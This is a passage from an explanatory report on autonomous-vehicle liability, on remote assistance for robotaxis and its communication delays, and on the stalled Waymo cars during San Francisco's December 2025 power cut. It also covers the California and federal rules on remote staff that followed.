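A rough calculation suggests that a manufacturer could afford to pay for ordinary crashes. Suppose a car drives 5,000 miles a year at Level 3, causes one crash every 2 million miles, and each crash costs $100,000. The average cost is $250 per car per year, a tenth of what Mercedes charged Americans for Drive Pilot. The manufacturer could add this cost to its price, and drivers' insurance premiums could fall because they already cover such crashes.

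If the same system were sold as Level 2, and the manufacturer had to pay a third of the cost in one crash out of 20, its average cost would drop from $250 to about $4 per car per year. That would give manufacturers a real incentive to leave the driver responsible, which supports Koopman's concern about companies that declare capable systems Level 2. These figures are invented and leave out rare, very large awards. The *Benavides* verdict alone equals the $250 annual cost for nearly a million cars. If juries often reach such verdicts in Level 2 cases, much of the advantage of staying at Level 2 disappears.

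Liability is therefore a plausible reason for a company to hesitate over Level 3, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding factor when Mercedes, BMW or Stellantis dropped it. Level 2 costs less, which would make it attractive even if the law treated both levels alike. To remove the legal incentive to choose Level 2, a legislature could make manufacturers share the cost of crashes in which a supervised system failed to brake and its driver monitoring failed to detect that the driver wasn't watching the road.

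## Who helps when nobody is at the wheel?

A robotaxi company cannot rely on its passengers to do any of the driving, so it has to provide any human help its cars still need. That help takes four forms.

| Kind of help | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Off site | Answers the car's questions or suggests a path, while the car keeps control of its steering and braking |
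| Remote driving | Off site | Steers and brakes over a data link |
| On-board safety monitor | In the car | Watches the drive and steps in if something goes wrong |
| Roadside crew | Travels to the car | Drives or tows a stuck car away |

### One request for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and their replies are the most detailed public account. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's reply describes a typical request from a robotaxi:

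1. The car recognises an ambiguous situation, such as unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, and stops safely.
2. It sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can also use its outside cameras and sensors.
3. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and follows the suggestion only if it detects no danger.
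5. If this fails, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send a crew.

Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for remote help, and usually resolve the question before an answer arrives. In one example from Waymo's reply, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

The car's final check works for hazards it can detect, like the cyclist. It is weaker when a remote assistant gives the car a wrong fact, because the car asked about something it was unsure of. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence was to blame, but has no evidence for either.

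### Why remote staff cannot prevent a sudden collision

Remote assistance cannot help when a car does not recognize its own error. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian, for example, sends no request for help. Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests, and the company says requests are not designed for avoiding collisions.

Even when a car requests help, it has to wait for a reply. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It says only that a full answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the five seconds in the table is an assumption.

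| Delay | Distance travelled at 30 mph (48 km/h) |
|---|---|
| 150 ms, one way to a US centre | 2.0 m |
| 250 ms, one way to a centre abroad | 3.4 m |
| 500 ms, to a centre abroad and back | 6.7 m |
| 5 s, for a full answer (assumed) | 67 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car will reach that point in 1.5 seconds unless it slows down. If it detects the pedestrian at once and brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, it stops about half a metre short. Transmitting a picture abroad and a reply back would use up that half second, leaving no time for anyone to look at the picture.

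Markey's office reports a one-way communication delay of 200 milliseconds for Nuro. For Motional, it reports 300 milliseconds from the car and 80 back. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. The office regards this range as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That concern is reasonable when a person steers remotely using an out-of-date picture, but much less convincing when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the assistant needs far longer than 300 milliseconds to understand the scene.

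### Remote driving and on-board monitors

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a crew. According to Tesla's reply, staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The 10 mph limit makes sense because a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at that speed, compared with 4 metres at 30 mph.

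Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The tool is close to remote driving, though at that speed the distinction matters little for safety.

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In its reply to Markey, Tesla calls the service "fully autonomous" and does not mention these monitors. The omission matters because a monitor can see the road and may catch a silent failure, while a remote assistant waiting for a request cannot. A good safety record with monitors on board would therefore be weak evidence of how the cars would perform without them. Monitors can also lose concentration, as the operator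 in Tempe did.

### What the companies disclose

| Question | Waymo's reply | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants on duty | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Cars per assistant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| One-way delay | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not disclosed |
| Average time to a full answer | "A matter of seconds" | Not disclosed |
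| Requests per mile or trip | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines became widely known when its safety chief confirmed it at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the company's assistants work there. A US team handles collisions and other complex events.

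Waymo had just over 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The ratio for cars on the road is lower because some cars are charging or parked, but Waymo keeps the exact figure confidential.

Its other numbers limit how much help the cars can be receiving. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. That is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly trips, even if the assistants are never idle, so they cannot be supervising every trip from start to finish.

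All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it is unclear from those percentages whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its system's performance because its cars resolve most of them on their own. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish the number of requests for which its cars waited for a response.

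Under SAE's definition, a Level 4 car may request advice as long as it can reach a safe stop without it. By that standard, frequent requests would not undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, although Markey's office thinks they would. The request rate is more useful for predicting how many cars will stop if the assistants cannot keep up.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and mobile networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed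 more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. It blames the backlog of requests and does not mention the mobile networks.

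Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, where they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. One car could stop several times, and the total includes some stops in ordinary traffic, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". Waymo has not published how many different cars stalled. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

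In an invented example, 70 assistants each spend 30 seconds on a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, so after 10 minutes a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, but during the power cut many of them needed help with the same question at once.

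Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its ride-hailing cars in San Francisco completed every trip that day. Those cars used driver assistance and had a person at the wheel who could handle a dark traffic light without asking anyone. The comparison shows the value of having a driver in the car, but it doesn't show that Tesla's software would have managed alone.

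Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations, though this means they rely more on their own perception. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but would not say when it would have more capacity. These changes should help in another power cut but may help less after an earthquake, when blocked streets could cause many different kinds of requests at once.

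### The harm that stopped cars cause

Stopping protects a robotaxi's passengers from some dangers, but the car can then block everyone else. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists what the city recorded on the day of the power cut:

- A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire.
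- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews.
- In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The first crew reached the substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably does not explain why that car was in the way. The ambulance set out at 5:14 pm, when the backlog was growing. SFMTA does not record what happened to the patient.

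The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of these incidents from those of the power cut, and that staff probably left many unreported because they were busy with the emergency.

San Francisco officials had already described unplanned stops that blocked traffic for minutes to hours in a January 2023 letter. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes the letter.

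### Rules on remote staff

California adopted new rules in April 2026. Remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The original proposal would have required a permit for both. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* also requires companies to state in their safety case the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and to describe the tests showing that their operations can handle these delays.

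Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. When officials tell a company to clear an area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1246*. The 30-second rule should prevent another 53-minute call spent mostly on hold, but a prompt answer helps an ambulance only if the company can then move the car.

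Companies must also report every "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so it would leave out more than 96% of the long stops during the power cut, including any in which a car held up traffic for ten minutes and then drove on. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

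San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make emergency planning an early priority, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, instead deals with exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles. A state bill, SB 1246, would go further on staffing. According to CalMatters, it would require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and require remote drivers to be in the United States. The state Senate had passed the bill 27 to 9 when the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed it in June.

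Markey's office reported in March 2026 that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception because its robotaxi needed an exemption from NHTSA. Zoox said in its reply that the exemption expressly allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. Markey planned a bill to set standards for all companies on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how long the delay may be.
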